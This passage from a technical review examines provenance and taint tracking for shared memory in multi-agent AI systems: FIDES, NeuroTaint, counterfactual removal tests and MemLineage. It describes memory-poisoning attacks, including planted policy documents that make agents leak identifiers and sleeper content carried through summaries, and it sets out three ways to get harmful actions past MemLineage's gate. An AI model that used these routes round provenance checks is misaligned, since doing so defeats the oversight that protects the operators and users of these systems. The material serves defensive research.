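Let C be the full context, x the prompt and y the model's answer. For a more permissive label L, let C_L be the part of the context whose labels are at or below L. Q measures how well the model predicts the answer y, using negative perplexity, which is higher when the answer is more likely. The smaller context passes the test if

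Q(y | x, C) − Q(y | x, C_L) ≤ λ,

where λ is the loss that the operator is willing to accept. The system then discards y, runs the model on C_L, and returns the new answer with the label L.

For agent B's schedule, the trusted part of the context is E2. The original schedule is probably just as likely without the price, so the system writes it again from E2 and labels it trusted. The budget fails the test and keeps the label U because the model has no good basis for predicting 12,000 euros without the price.

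The method is safe because it discards the original answer. The influence estimate decides only whether to try again, so a low estimate can't hide a real descendant. If the estimate is wrong, the new schedule may be worse than the old one, but the price still can't have influenced it through the context.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method with Llama 2 models on three datasets:

| Dataset | Result with the 7B model | Result with the 70B model |
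|---|---|---|
| Made-up personal records, 14 documents per question | found the exact set of best labels in 86% of cases | 86% |
| Pairs of reliable and unreliable news articles | improved the label in 57% of the cases where this was possible | 39% |
| 40 short agent conversations | improved 17 of the 20 labels that could improve | 19 of 20 |

The headline figure of 85% is the 17 out of 20. In the news dataset, the label could improve for only 647 of 3,465 questions. The 7B model succeeded on 57% of those, or about 11% of all questions. In the agent conversations where the label could improve, the new answers matched the reference answers about as well as the old ones did.

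They also tried asking the model which documents it used. With 14 documents, the 70B model named exactly the right ones in only 13% of cases. In the simpler agent conversations, asking the model improved 80% of the labels that could be improved. Self-reports are therefore least useful when a question draws on many entries.

The method assumes that the input labels are correct. It is guaranteed to find every suitable label only if adding a document never makes the answer less likely. This is often false because irrelevant text can distract a model. The results also depend heavily on λ.

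The method needs two extra model calls when there are only two labels, one to test the answer and one to rewrite it, but the number of calls can grow exponentially when every entry has its own label. An attacker can also block useful work by adding distracting text that stops the label from improving, though this does not make the output unsafe.

Siddiqui and colleagues see it as an advantage that a trusted source can endorse an untrusted claim by repeating it. This could be dangerous in a shared store. If the manager copies the price of 12 euros from E1 into a trusted price list, the budget passes the test and becomes trusted, although nobody has rechecked the supplier's page.

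### When a labelled value enters the store

Agent C gets the warning in agent B's label only if the label stays with the entry. *MemLineage* claims that FIDES doesn't carry labels over when a model derives and saves a new entry, and that it erases them at the end of a run. The FIDES paper, by Costa and colleagues, only partly supports this.

In the formal model, saving an entry is an ordinary tool call. The saved entry's label is the join of the call's label, the labels of its arguments, and the labels of all stored data that the tool may have read. If agent B writes the budget in an untrusted context, the budget is stored as untrusted, and the output of any tool that reads it later in the same run is also labeled untrusted.

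The formal model covers a single run, from a labelled store to a labelled answer to the user. It doesn't define what happens to the store's labels afterward, so an operator could save them and start the next run with them, and the rules would work unchanged.

In the AgentDojo tests, wrapper functions around the tools assign labels each time a tool reads data. Costa and colleagues don't describe saving a computed label with a new item, and they don't test whether a label reaches a later run. If agent C reads the budget in a new run, the wrapper needs a rule for labeling an entry that agent B wrote. The table shows how the outcome depends on that rule under an ordering policy that requires trusted arguments.

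| Rule for entries from earlier runs | Budget (E3) | Schedule (E4) | Purchase order (E6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the label saved with the entry | U | T | stopped |
| Trust everything the team's own agents wrote | T | T | goes out with the wrong price |
| Distrust everything in memory | U | U | stopped, along with orders based only on trusted entries |

The loss of labels across runs is therefore a gap in the implementation rather than an inherent limit of information-flow control. *SPA* stores a label with each item and joins it back in when an agent retrieves the item in a later query. *MemLineage* also stores a label in each entry and adds a signature, which a later section covers.

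For saved labels to be specific enough, a search tool also has to report which entries it actually read. Otherwise, if the tool may read any entry in the store, the FIDES rule gives its result the join of every label there, and a search that returns only the order volume would still be labeled untrusted because of E1.

Even then, a saved label of U can hold back the purchase order but can't show which entries to fix when someone corrects the price. Those are the entries that came from E1, but an entry copied from an unrelated web page has the same label as the budget.

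## Reconstructing influence from logs: NeuroTaint and counterfactual tests

Many stores keep neither labels nor parent lists, so someone who finds the wrong price has to infer its effects from the log. The AgentTrails prototype does this partly by looking for strings that two tool calls share, but a language model often uses information from one call in another without repeating any string.

### How a source disappears from the text

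Suppose agent C's report says "the purchase fits within this quarter's limit". The sentence depends on the price of 12 euros but repeats no word or number from E1. A source can also influence a decision, which is an implicit flow that TaintDroid and FIDES do not track. If agent C chose this supplier because 12 euros looked cheap, the order might contain only the supplier's name and the quantity.

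*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which looks for both kinds of influence after a run has finished. It reads a log of prompts, reasoning, tool calls and memory operations. A policy file lists the tools that bring in untrusted data (sources) and the tools whose use has consequences (sinks). NeuroTaint checks whether each source influenced each later sink call that it could have reached.

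| Kind of flow | In the price example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Copied content | the order repeats "12 euros" | a marker or shared text |
| Reworded content | the report says "a dozen euros apiece" | similar embeddings |
| Influence on a decision | agent C chooses the supplier because of the price | a model's judgment about what would have happened otherwise |
| Reuse in a later session | agent C reads the price note a week later | saved labels, plus one of the checks above |

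Cai and colleagues treat copied and reworded content as one class. NeuroTaint applies its checks in order of cost and stops at the first match:

1. **Marker.** When a source returns data, NeuroTaint appends a unique random code. If the code appears in a sink call, the data almost certainly reached it.
2. **Shared text.** It divides the length of the longest sequence common to both texts by the length of the shorter text. A result of 0.15 or more counts as a match.
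3. **Similar meaning.** It compares the embeddings of the two texts and requires a cosine of at least 0.60, or 0.85 for text retrieved from memory.
4. **Similar passages.** It splits a long source into chunks and compares each one with the sink call, because one relevant paragraph has little effect on the embedding of a whole page.
5. **Causal judgment.** If the other checks find nothing, it replaces the source with a neutral text such as "No relevant information found" and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call.

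The marker has to be in the data during the run, so it can't be used on old logs that lack it. It also slightly changes what the agents read. The causal judgment is a prediction, because the published prompt has a model compare two versions of the history. However, one example in the paper describes querying the agent again.

### From separate checks to a path

NeuroTaint stores its findings in a graph with a node for each tool call. Each edge carries the source's label, the check that found the link, and a confidence value. When an agent saves data to memory, NeuroTaint saves the labels in the entry's metadata and reloads them when an agent retrieves the entry. Retrieval alone doesn't count as influence. For example, if an agent saves a note from a web page and one of the checks links a later purchase order to that note, the report shows the path from the page through the note to the order.

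This is narrower than a forward trace. The budget and the schedule are entries in memory, so NeuroTaint would not assess them unless the team also listed the memory-writing tool as a sink. It would then have to check each write separately against every source that might have reached it.

### TaintBench

Cai and colleagues knew of no benchmark that labels flows from sources to sinks, so they built TaintBench. It has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 open-source agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted content is supposed to reach or influence the sink. In the other half, the source and the sink both occur but are unrelated. Cai and colleagues ran every scenario five times, using GPT-4.1 mini for the agents, and counted a flow as detected if the system flagged it in at least three runs.

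| Scenarios | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flow present** | | | |
| Marker or copied text | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Relevant passages in a longer source | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Rewording over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Influence on a decision | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Reuse across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Other | 13 | 12 | 4 |
| **No flow** | | | |
| Source and sink on the same topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
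| Content the model could know anyway | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Other controls | 180 | 1 | 94 |

Over-marking lowers precision, the share of flagged scenarios that contain a flow, and missed descendants lower recall, the share of real flows that the system flags. NeuroTaint reached 92.1% precision and 93.5% recall, against 50.5% and 54.0% for FIDES. Its results across sessions were good overall, but on the memory service Mem0 it flagged only 7 of 10 real flows, its lowest recall on any framework.

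NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the source and the sink merely shared a topic. Such false positives could be common in a team's memory, where most entries concern the same few subjects. For example, the delivery schedule might be flagged because it names the same part as the price note. If 100 of the 200 scenarios without a flow had involved only a shared topic and NeuroTaint had flagged them all, its precision would have been about 187/287, or 65%.

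The labels also describe what should happen in each scenario. Two authors reviewed the scenario templates and sample runs but did not rerun the agents without the source to test for influence. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the scenarios, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 54.7%, partly because the model refused some attacks. The benchmark counts the flows from those attacks as misses, even though they never took place.

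The audit took an average of 0.25 seconds per execution unit. Where token counts were available, a causal judgment used an average of 457 tokens, which suggests that the histories were short. Auditing long sessions would use more tokens because the judge's input must include the history.

### Is FIDES a fair baseline?

FIDES has to allow or block a tool call before it happens, while NeuroTaint can analyze a finished log. FIDES is therefore conservative and would likely raise many false alarms when the benchmark tests whether the source actually influenced the call.

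The baseline's low recall is harder to explain, because the basic FIDES planner treats every call after an untrusted read as untrusted and so should catch nearly every flow within a session. Yet the baseline missed 15 of the 60 flows in which the text or marker was copied. It flagged nothing on four frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses, and its recall on the other 16 was 67.5%. Flagging all 400 scenarios would have given 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) of 0.667, while the FIDES baseline scored 0.522. This suggests that the connection to the frameworks, or a simplified version of the method, caused part of the gap.

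The two systems scored almost the same on existing agent-security benchmarks, with equal F1 scores on ToolEmu and a difference of 0.001 on InjecAgent. Those benchmarks label unsafe actions, so they don't test NeuroTaint's main claim. But NeuroTaint's large lead comes from a benchmark that its own developers created.

The advantage across sessions is more credible. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) found that FIDES blocked 99 of 101 attacks within a session but none after a new session began, because it hadn't saved its labels. When they saved a label with each external document and used a filter to remove certain instructions from labeled documents, 98 of the 101 attacks failed. In a separate set of 55 demonstrations, the label always survived but the filter stopped only 38 attacks, so saving labels isn't enough by itself.

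### Removing an entry and running the task again

A counterfactual test replaces the judge's prediction with an experiment. The tester removes or changes an entry, reruns the task, and checks whether the output changes. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that any claim about which part of an agent's history caused its behavior needs this kind of evidence, or an estimator validated against it. Scores based on human or model labels can be misleading. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites a finding that always blaming the last step is correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing test suites, but does little better than chance on failures whose cause a replay can confirm.

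Removing an entry and replacing it test different things. Agent B can't calculate a budget without a price, so removing E1 shows only that the budget depends on having one. Changing 12 euros to 21 shows the effect of the mistake. If the store always returns a fixed number of matches, such as the best three, removing one also brings in the fourth-best, so the agent's prompt changes in two ways.

The tester must also decide where to restart. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps all earlier steps fixed and edits only the context of one decision, because rerunning the whole task takes a lot of computation and later steps may diverge for unrelated reasons. This is enough to test E1's influence on the delivery schedule, because agent B had E1 in its context when it wrote the schedule. It is not enough for the report, because agent C never read E1, so its context has no E1 to edit.

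| Entry tested | Steps rerun with a price of 21 euros | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| E4, schedule | agent B's schedule | same date and quantity | no influence found |
| E5, report | agent C's report only | same report, because E3 still says 12,000 euros | real influence missed |
| E5, report | the budget and schedule, then the report | the report says 21,000 euros | influence found |

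Testing an indirect descendant requires rerunning the steps in between. *CausalFlow* (2026) reruns every step after the changed one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp similarly note that if an error has already changed the agent's environment, correcting only the history given to the agent won't show the error's total effect.

The error may also remain in the conversation after someone corrects it in the store. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) separates the memory and conversation routes in chat models with long-term memory. Repairing memory helped more than repairing the conversation, but only repairing both nearly eliminated the remaining errors. A test that changes E1 but leaves "12 euros" in an old message can therefore underestimate the price's influence.

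### The Misattribution Gap

Ahad and colleagues used removal to find a planted document in a shared store. Three agents look up policies, analyze them and write a report, and their outputs go back into the store. The planted document reads like a company policy and leads the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that the real rules forbid.

Three methods that use only the log did badly on 64 cases of confirmed harm from such documents. One attributed the harm to the model in all 64 cases, another did so in half of them, and the third was inconclusive in all of them. The paper calls this failure the misattribution gap. Retraining the model in response would leave the document in place.

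Their alternative, Counterfactual Composition Testing, works as follows:

1. Run the agents three times with the full store. If most runs show no harm, stop.
2. Sort the entries by how often the agents retrieve them.
3. Remove the most frequently retrieved entry and run the agents three more times.
4. If most of these runs show no harm, name that entry as the cause. Otherwise, put it back and try the next one.

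The test identified the planted document in 21 of 24 attack scenarios, or 87.5%. This total excludes one further scenario in which the harm did not recur in the initial runs; counting it as a miss would reduce the result to 84%. RAGForensics, a baseline that evaluates documents by their content, found none of the planted documents.

In the three failures, the model kept writing patient identifiers after the document was gone. Ahad and colleagues attribute this to the model and to clinical vocabulary that had accumulated in earlier outputs. In a shared memory, entries derived from a removed entry can likewise preserve its influence.

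The test raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios, but 14 is too few to rule out a real false-alarm rate of up to about 19%. The test also stops after its initial runs if it finds no harm, so harmless scenarios are probably weak evidence of how often it attributes real harm to the wrong entry. The published figures come from the sixth version of the experiment. Two earlier versions each had one false alarm, and the researchers changed the number of trials and replaced a test entry before the experiment met all their success criteria.

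### The retrieval-coverage dilemma

Ahad and colleagues argue that an attacker who uses a single document must get it to several agents to do its full damage, but that being retrieved for very different queries makes the document conspicuous. They measure the spread of these queries with a coverage score. For three agents, they give each pair of queries a value equal to the distance between the two queries' embeddings if the document appears in the results for both, or 0 if it doesn't, and then average the values over all pairs.

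The planted documents scored between 1.48 and 1.54, while eight ordinary documents scored 0. The printed formula caps the average distance between three embeddings at 1.5, so the published scores probably use a different scale. Of 25 tested variants with narrower relevance, 11 scored below the detection threshold, and the attack stopped working in all 11.

This result covers only single documents. According to the paper, several narrow documents could share the harm without any one standing out. The result also doesn't apply to honest mistakes. Only agent B retrieved E1, the entry with the wrong price, so E1 would have a coverage score of 0 even though it led to a wrong purchase order. A search that starts with the most frequently retrieved entries might reach E1 late.

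### Two entries that hide each other

Suppose the store also contains E0, the catalogue entry with the same price of 12 euros. If the tester removes only E1 or only E0, the budget stays at 12,000 euros, so neither entry appears to matter. The tester has to remove both to see their influence. Removing E1 alone also fails when an agent has copied its price into a summary. The tester would then have to remove E1 and its descendants, which requires the lineage that the test was supposed to recover.

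*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) examines a related problem in which a failure occurs only if two steps both go wrong. Correcting either step prevents the failure, so testing each step separately assigns full blame to both. Shah divides the blame with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding each step over all possible orders. For E0 and E1, whichever entry comes first gets all the credit, so each receives one half on average. In a synthetic test of the two-step failure, the method gave the two responsible steps 0.44 and 0.45 and a third step almost nothing. The total of 0.909 was close to the exact value of 0.91, but the study did not measure the method's accuracy on real agent runs.

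### Random variation and the number of runs

Suppose agent B proposes delivery in 10 days in 80% of runs and 12 days in the rest, whatever the price. One run with E1 and one without will disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, so a single comparison would wrongly mark the schedule as influenced by E1 that often.

A majority vote among three runs can still blame the wrong entry. If the harm appears in 80% of runs whichever unrelated entry the tester removes, at least two of three runs will be harmless about 10% of the time, and the test will wrongly blame the removed entry. With ten unrelated entries ahead of the real cause, the chance of blaming at least one of them is 1 − 0.896¹⁰, or about 67%. Nine runs per entry would reduce it to about 18%. In Ahad and colleagues' tests, the planted documents were near the top of the list, which limited this risk.

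Shah instead reports how often an outcome occurs, with a confidence interval. But rerunning from an early step also changes every later random choice, which can make an irrelevant step seem important. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a new choice still has a clear effect on the outcome.

Restoring a saved state may not reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 states of a simulated environment with randomly failing tools, using a fixed program instead of a language model. Although the snapshots were identical, the continuation differed from the original in 9 states at a 5% failure rate and in 20 states at 20%. The snapshots omitted the position of the random number generator, and including it removed the differences. In a small check of a hosted language model, none of four repeated calls gave the same reply, despite identical inputs and seeds. Counterfactual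 tests therefore need reruns without any change as a baseline.

Testing n suspected entries one at a time, with r repetitions, takes r(n + 1) runs, including the runs with the full store. Testing all pairs as well takes r(1 + n + n(n − 1)/2) runs, and testing every combination takes r·2ⁿ. The table uses r = 10.

| Suspected entries | One at a time | Singles and pairs | Every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
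| 5 | 60 | 160 | 320 |
| 20 | 210 | 2,110 | 10,485,760 |
| 100 | 1,010 | 50,510 | about 1.3 × 10³¹ |

Shah's method samples some of the possible orders to stay within a budget, at the price of less certain estimates.

These numbers apply when the tester is looking for an unknown cause. If someone already knows that E1 is wrong, ten runs with 12 euros and ten with 21 are enough for a first comparison, however many entries the store holds. Each run still has to repeat the steps that E1 might have affected. If agents took 1,000 steps after E1, the 20 runs would repeat 20,000 steps. A reliable record that narrowed the 1,000 steps to 50 would reduce that total to 1,000.

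## Signed memory entries with weighted parents: MemLineage

MemLineage, a memory system from May 2026, builds this kind of record as agents write. Each entry lists its parents with an estimate of how much each one influenced the text, and a digital signature shows whether anyone has changed the entry since. When an agent proposes a consequential action, an action gate checks the ancestry of the entries that led to it.

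### The fields of an entry

Under the format in *MemLineage*, agent B's budget would look roughly like this:

| Field | Value for the budget |
|---|---|
| Identifier | E3 |
| Content | 12,000 euros |
| Writer | agent B |
| Source hash | fingerprint of the original data behind the entry |
| Context hash | fingerprint of agent B's prompt at the time |
| Trust level | 3 |
| Parents | E1, E2 |
| Weights | 0.9, 0.9 |
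| Time and nonce | time of writing and a random value used only once |
| Signature | agent B's signature over all the fields above |

Trust levels run from 0 to 3, with higher numbers for less safe entries. Level 0 means trusted, 1 means derived from trusted entries, 2 means derived from untrusted ones, and 3 means external content such as a web page. E1 comes from a public page, so it gets 3. The purchasing manager entered E2, so it gets 0.

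An auditor can't recover the prompt from the context hash. But if the team saves its prompts elsewhere, the auditor can use the hash to confirm that a saved copy is genuine, and so learn what agent B could see.

### A signature identifies the writer

Each writer signs entries with a private key, and a registry on the host computer holds the matching public keys. When an agent retrieves an entry, the software checks the signature and drops the entry if the check fails. An outsider therefore can't add an entry in agent B's name, and nobody can change the budget's trust level from 3 to 0 without invalidating the signature. NeuroTaint keeps its labels in ordinary metadata, without this protection.

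A valid signature on E1 proves that agent A wrote "12 euros", but the supplier's page still lists 21 euros. The signature on the budget covers the list of parents, but it proves only that agent B's software signed that list. If the software had left out E1, the signature would be just as valid.

This matters most for summaries. If an attacker plants a false claim on a web page and agent B summarizes the page, the summary carries agent B's genuine signature, just as a summary of reliable notes would. A system that checks only signatures therefore can't tell the two summaries apart.

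### The append-only log

Signatures don't reveal whether someone has deleted an entry. MemLineage therefore adds every entry to a Merkle tree, a structure that Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, used for public logs of website certificates. The software hashes each entry's identifier and signature, then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. For the six entries, the tree looks like this:

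```
             root
           /      \
       H1234       H56
       /   \       /  \
     H12   H34    E5   E6
     / \   / \
   E1  E2 E3  E4
```

To prove that the budget, E3, is in the log, the software supplies H12, H56 and the hash of E4. The reader combines the hash of E3 with that of E4 to get H34, adds H12 to get H1234, and adds H56 to get the root. If the result matches the known root, E3 is in the log. The proof stays short because doubling the number of entries adds only about one hash to it.

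Removing E1 from the tree would change the root, but a reader can detect this only by comparing the new root with an earlier one. Laurie and colleagues also define a proof that a newer tree contains all of an older one unchanged. MemLineage keeps its root on the host that runs the agent, so the log offers little protection against someone who controls that host, a case its developers exclude.

To delete an entry, the host adds a marker with the entry's identifier and the reason. The original hash stays in the tree, so the log can still prove that the entry existed, but not what it contained if the store no longer has the text.

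### How a warning passes from parent to child

Each link from a parent p to a child c has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1. The operator sets a threshold τ, and a new entry takes the worst trust level among the parents whose weight exceeds it:

trust(c) = max { trust(p) : p is a parent of c and w(p, c) > τ }

With τ = 0.30 and the weights in the table above, both of the budget's parents count. Their levels are 3 and 0, so the budget gets 3. The definition of level 2 would fit the budget better, but the formula copies the parent's number, and the gate treats both 2 and 3 as untrusted.

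MemLineage derives a guarantee called Untrusted-Path Persistence from this rule. If a chain of links starts at an entry with level 2 or 3 and every weight along it exceeds τ, the last entry also has level 2 or 3. At each link, the software takes the maximum level over a set of parents that includes the untrusted one, so the child's level can't be lower than that parent's. An attacker can't get around this by adding trusted parents or waiting for a new session.

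The guarantee depends on every link in the chain being recorded with a weight above τ, and the theorem does not make that likely. If one link is missing or its weight is not above τ, the warning disappears from everything further along that chain.

### Three ways to set the weights

The **everything in view** method gives a weight of 1 to each entry that the agent retrieved or received from a tool. It needs no extra model call.

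A second language model, the **judge**, reads the new entry and its possible parents and scores each parent's influence. This takes one extra model call per write. Because a parent may contain instructions aimed at the judge, the software passes all entries as quoted data and tells the judge not to follow any instructions in them. It also considers at most 20 parents and cuts each to its first 2,000 characters, so the judge would not see a price further down a long page.

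A language model's attention weights determine how much each part of the text draws on each earlier part. MemLineage would add up the attention from the new entry to each parent. This requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide.

The table applies the first two methods to agent B's entries with τ = 0.30. The judge's scores are invented.

| Method | Weights of E1 and E2 for the budget | Budget | Weights of E1 and E2 for the schedule | Schedule |
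|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in view | 1.0 and 1.0 | untrusted | 1.0 and 1.0 | untrusted |
| Judge, accurate | 0.9 and 0.9 | untrusted | 0.1 and 0.9 | trusted |
| Judge, overlooks the multiplication | 0.2 and 0.9 | trusted | 0.1 and 0.9 | trusted |

Counting everything in view as an influence marks the schedule unnecessarily. An accurate judge avoids this, but one that fails to detect that 12,000 is 12 times 1,000 also clears the budget, so the purchase order can go out. Unlike the permissive method of Siddiqui and colleagues, MemLineage keeps the original text, so text with a low score can still have influenced the result.

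If the judge's service is unavailable, the software assigns a low weight, which *MemLineage* describes as the safe choice. But under the rule above, a low weight removes the parent's warning, so an outage could cause an untrusted entry to be treated as trusted.

The record keeps weak parents, which is useful for a forward trace. The schedule still lists E1 as a parent with a weight of 0.1. Once someone discovers the wrong price, an auditor can follow all recorded links, or start with the strong ones if time is short. MemLineage's tests measure whether the gate blocks actions, not how completely such a trace would find the damage.

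### Attention is not yet a tested option

MemLineage describes attention as the strongest of the three methods but leaves its evaluation to later work. The attention formula also needs rescaling, because it adds attention across all layers and heads (the parallel attention units in each layer) and the total can exceed 1.

Research on a related task suggests that a plain sum or average would work poorly. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) looked for malicious texts in a long prompt that had caused an answer. It found that only a few words in an influential text carry informative attention weights, so including the other words in an average dilutes the signal. Attention also spreads out when several texts could each have led to the answer. In the price example, the catalogue entry E0 also contains the 12 euros, so attention could be split between E0 and E1, leaving both below τ.

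The method averages attention over only the words that receive the most, and repeats the measurement on random subsets of the texts. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, it reached 0.95 for both precision and recall, against 0.80 for an earlier method, and took about 10 seconds per case. These figures may not hold for a shared memory, because finding a planted instruction may be easier than deciding whether an ordinary price influenced an ordinary schedule.

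### How the warning fades over several summaries

Suppose agents summarize the price note, then summarize the summary, and so on. MemLineage's developers model a judge that becomes less confident at each step, with a weight at step k of

wₖ = 0.9 · 0.7ᵏ⁻¹

| Step | Weight | τ = 0.10 | τ = 0.30 | τ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | warning kept | warning kept | warning kept |
| 2 | 0.63 | kept | kept | kept |
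| 3 | 0.44 | kept | kept | lost |
| 4 | 0.31 | kept | kept | lost |
| 5 | 0.22 | kept | lost | lost |

A higher threshold makes the system more permissive because fewer parents count. At τ = 0.30, a test with one summary would look safe, but the system would trust the fifth summary.

*MemLineage* recommends a threshold of at most 0.10 for chains of up to five steps. That is the largest tested value that works, and the next value tested was 0.30. By the formula, any threshold below about 0.216 keeps the warning through step five. Even 0.10 is too high for longer chains, because the weight at step eight is about 0.07.

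The decay is an assumption. The developers used a script in place of a real judge, and the weights did not fall in two of the script's four schedules. A judge compares an entry with its direct parent, so it isn't obvious why the judge's confidence should fall with distance from the first source. It might instead miss links at random. If it recognized each link with 90% probability, independently of the others, a warning would survive five steps in about 59% of chains (0.9⁵).

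### Tagged retrieval and the action gate

When an agent searches the memory, the software checks each retrieved entry's signature and its place in the log. It then puts the entry into the prompt between two markers that give its identifier and trust level. The gate reads these markers, so it doesn't rely on the model to report which entries it used.

Suppose agent C retrieves the budget and proposes an order for 12,000 euros. The gate finds the retrieved entries that the order's arguments mention and takes their worst trust level. It also applies a rule for each tool that says which kinds of source may supply each argument. For example, an untrusted note may appear in the prompt but may not determine who receives a payment. The gate then has five possible responses:

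| Response | Effect on the purchase order |
|---|---|
| Allow | the order goes out, which requires that no untrusted entry supports it |
| Deny | the software refuses the order |
| Ask the user | the manager decides |
| Strip and retry | the software removes the budget from the prompt and agent C tries again |
| Repair and retry | the software replaces 12,000 with an amount from a trusted source, such as an authenticated quotation for 21,000 |

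The last response works only if the store has such a source. Matching arguments to entries can also miss an implicit flow, such as agent C choosing the supplier because of the low price.

### Scripted attacks

The main tests use fixed scripts instead of a language model. They compare MemLineage against a system with no defence and against a version that has signatures and a log but doesn't pass warnings from parent to child.

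| Attack | How the false content gets in | No defence | Signatures only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modeled on AgentPoison | the attacker writes an entry without a registered key | succeeds | blocked | blocked |
| Modeled on MemoryGraft | the agent accepts a message or document and signs the entry | succeeds | succeeds | blocked |
| Sleeper via derivation | the agent summarizes planted text and signs the summary | succeeds | succeeds | blocked |

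The signature check stops only attackers who have no key. In a second script, an agent summarizes an outside vendor's document in one session and stores the summary under the user's key. In the next session, it retrieves only the summary and tries to send an email. With signatures alone, the summary has no recorded parents and counts as trusted, so the email goes out. MemLineage keeps the link from the summary to the document, so it blocks the email.

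Each result comes from one fixed sequence of events. The scripts gave identical output in all 1,000 runs, which shows that the software is consistent but not how often it would stop a real attack. In these attack tests, MemLineage gave every entry in view a weight of 1, so the tests did not measure whether a judge would set the weights well.

### Tests with language models

The developers repeated the vendor scenario with three hosted models. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

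| Model | Unwanted emails without a defence | With MemLineage |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.3-codex | 25% of 20 runs (11% to 47%) | 0% (0% to 16%) |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 20% of 10 runs (6% to 51%) | 0% (0% to 28%) |
| gpt-5.2 | none | none |

The results are in the expected direction, but the samples are small. With gpt-5.4-mini, there were two emails in ten runs under one condition and none in ten under the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

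MemLineage also tests the gate in front of the tools in AgentDojo, using six combinations of a banking task and an attack. In a second version of the test, the agent is set up to treat records returned by tools as trusted instructions, which makes the agent much easier to attack.

| Defence | Attacks, ordinary agent | Tasks completed | Attacks, vulnerable agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
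| None | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Signatures only | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| MemLineage, deny | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| MemLineage, strip and retry | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| MemLineage, repair and retry | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

*MemLineage* reports four completed tasks in one place and two in another for the ordinary agent with the deny setting. Zero successful attacks out of six is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 39%, using the same kind of interval that the developers used for the emails. AgentDojo has no memory that lasts across sessions, so these runs test the gate but not the record of parents.

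The repair setting also depended on trusted amounts and recipients taken from the benchmark's correct answers. A real deployment would need an authenticated source for these, such as a bank's invoice system, and without one the gate could only refuse the payment. In the strip-and-retry setting, the agent often proposed the same payment again. In the vulnerable version, the gate refused 31 calls across the six tasks with strip-and-retry, compared with four with repair.

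### Harmless tasks

MemLineage allowed all four harmless tasks in its scripted tests. Two involved sending an email on the basis of trusted entries, and two answering a question using an outside document. A defence that withheld all memories blocked the three attacks but failed all four tasks.

The four tasks leave out the case most likely to cause trouble, a legitimate action by an agent that has both trusted and untrusted entries in view. If agent C books a delivery from the schedule, the action depends only on the manager's order volume. But if everything in view counts as a parent, the schedule is untrusted, and a gate in deny mode would refuse the booking. Checking each argument helped in the developers' test of mixed contexts, described earlier, but the trusted values in that test were still available separately, and the schedule no longer keeps them separate.

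### Timings

The software adds little time compared with a language-model call, which typically takes 100 milliseconds or more.

| Operation | Median time in microseconds |
|---|---|
| Sign an entry | 27.5 |
| Check a signature | 80.8 |
| Write an entry, all steps | 213.6 |
| Check and tag eight retrieved entries | 717.8 |
| Create a log proof, 16 entries in the log | 16.4 |
| Create a log proof, 256 entries in the log | 298.7 |
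| Check a log proof, 64 entries in the log | 3.2 |

These figures don't include the judge, whose extra call would take far longer than everything else in the table.

The time needed to create a log proof grows almost linearly with the number of entries, not logarithmically as *MemLineage* states. When the log grew from 16 to 256 entries, a factor of 16, the time rose by a factor of 18. Logarithmic growth would only have doubled the time, because the proof grows from four hashes to eight. The software probably recalculates the whole tree for every proof. A tree over 16 entries has 15 internal hashes and one over 256 has 255, which is 17 times as many.

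If the trend continued, a proof would take about 12 milliseconds in a log of 10,000 entries and about 117 milliseconds in one of 100,000. An agent that retrieved eight entries from the larger log would wait almost a second for the proofs. Storing the internal hashes should avoid most of this work. A complete check of a retrieved entry took 81.9 microseconds, only about one microsecond longer than the signature check, so that time can't include creating a proof.

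### An entry with no recorded parent counts as trusted

If no parent has a weight above τ, the rule has no values to take the maximum of, so MemLineage gives the entry level 0. This default is meant to keep the system from assuming an untrusted ancestor without evidence. It is also the most permissive choice for the gate, because failing to record a parent has the same effect as finding the entry safe.

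MemLineage can fail to record some of an entry's parents, even when everything in the agent's context is supposed to count as a parent. The middleware that connects it to LangGraph, a framework for building agents, stores the results of the most recent search and uses them as the possible parents of the next entry, but the agent's context can contain much more than those results.

| What agent B does before writing the budget | Recorded parents | Budget |
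|---|---|---|
| One search returns E1 and E2 | E1, E2 | untrusted |
| A search for the price, then one for the volume | E2 | trusted |
| Agent A sends the price in a direct message | none | trusted |

In the second row, agent B still has the price in its context and uses it, but the later search has replaced the earlier results. A developer can prevent this by collecting the results of all searches in the agent's current context, or by listing the parents explicitly with each write.

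An attacker can also exploit the default. The developers describe three ways to do so and give a stricter setting for each. In scripted checks, all three got a harmful action past the gate at τ = 0.30.

| Weakness | Example that gets through | Stricter setting | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent not recorded | an entry with no parents | refuse sensitive actions based on entries without parents | 1 of 4 |
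| Link too weak | an untrusted parent at 0.20 beside strong trusted ones | count every parent with a weight above 0 | 0 of 4 |
| Weights fall over a chain | 0.22 at the fifth summary | lower τ for chains of summaries | 0 of 4 |

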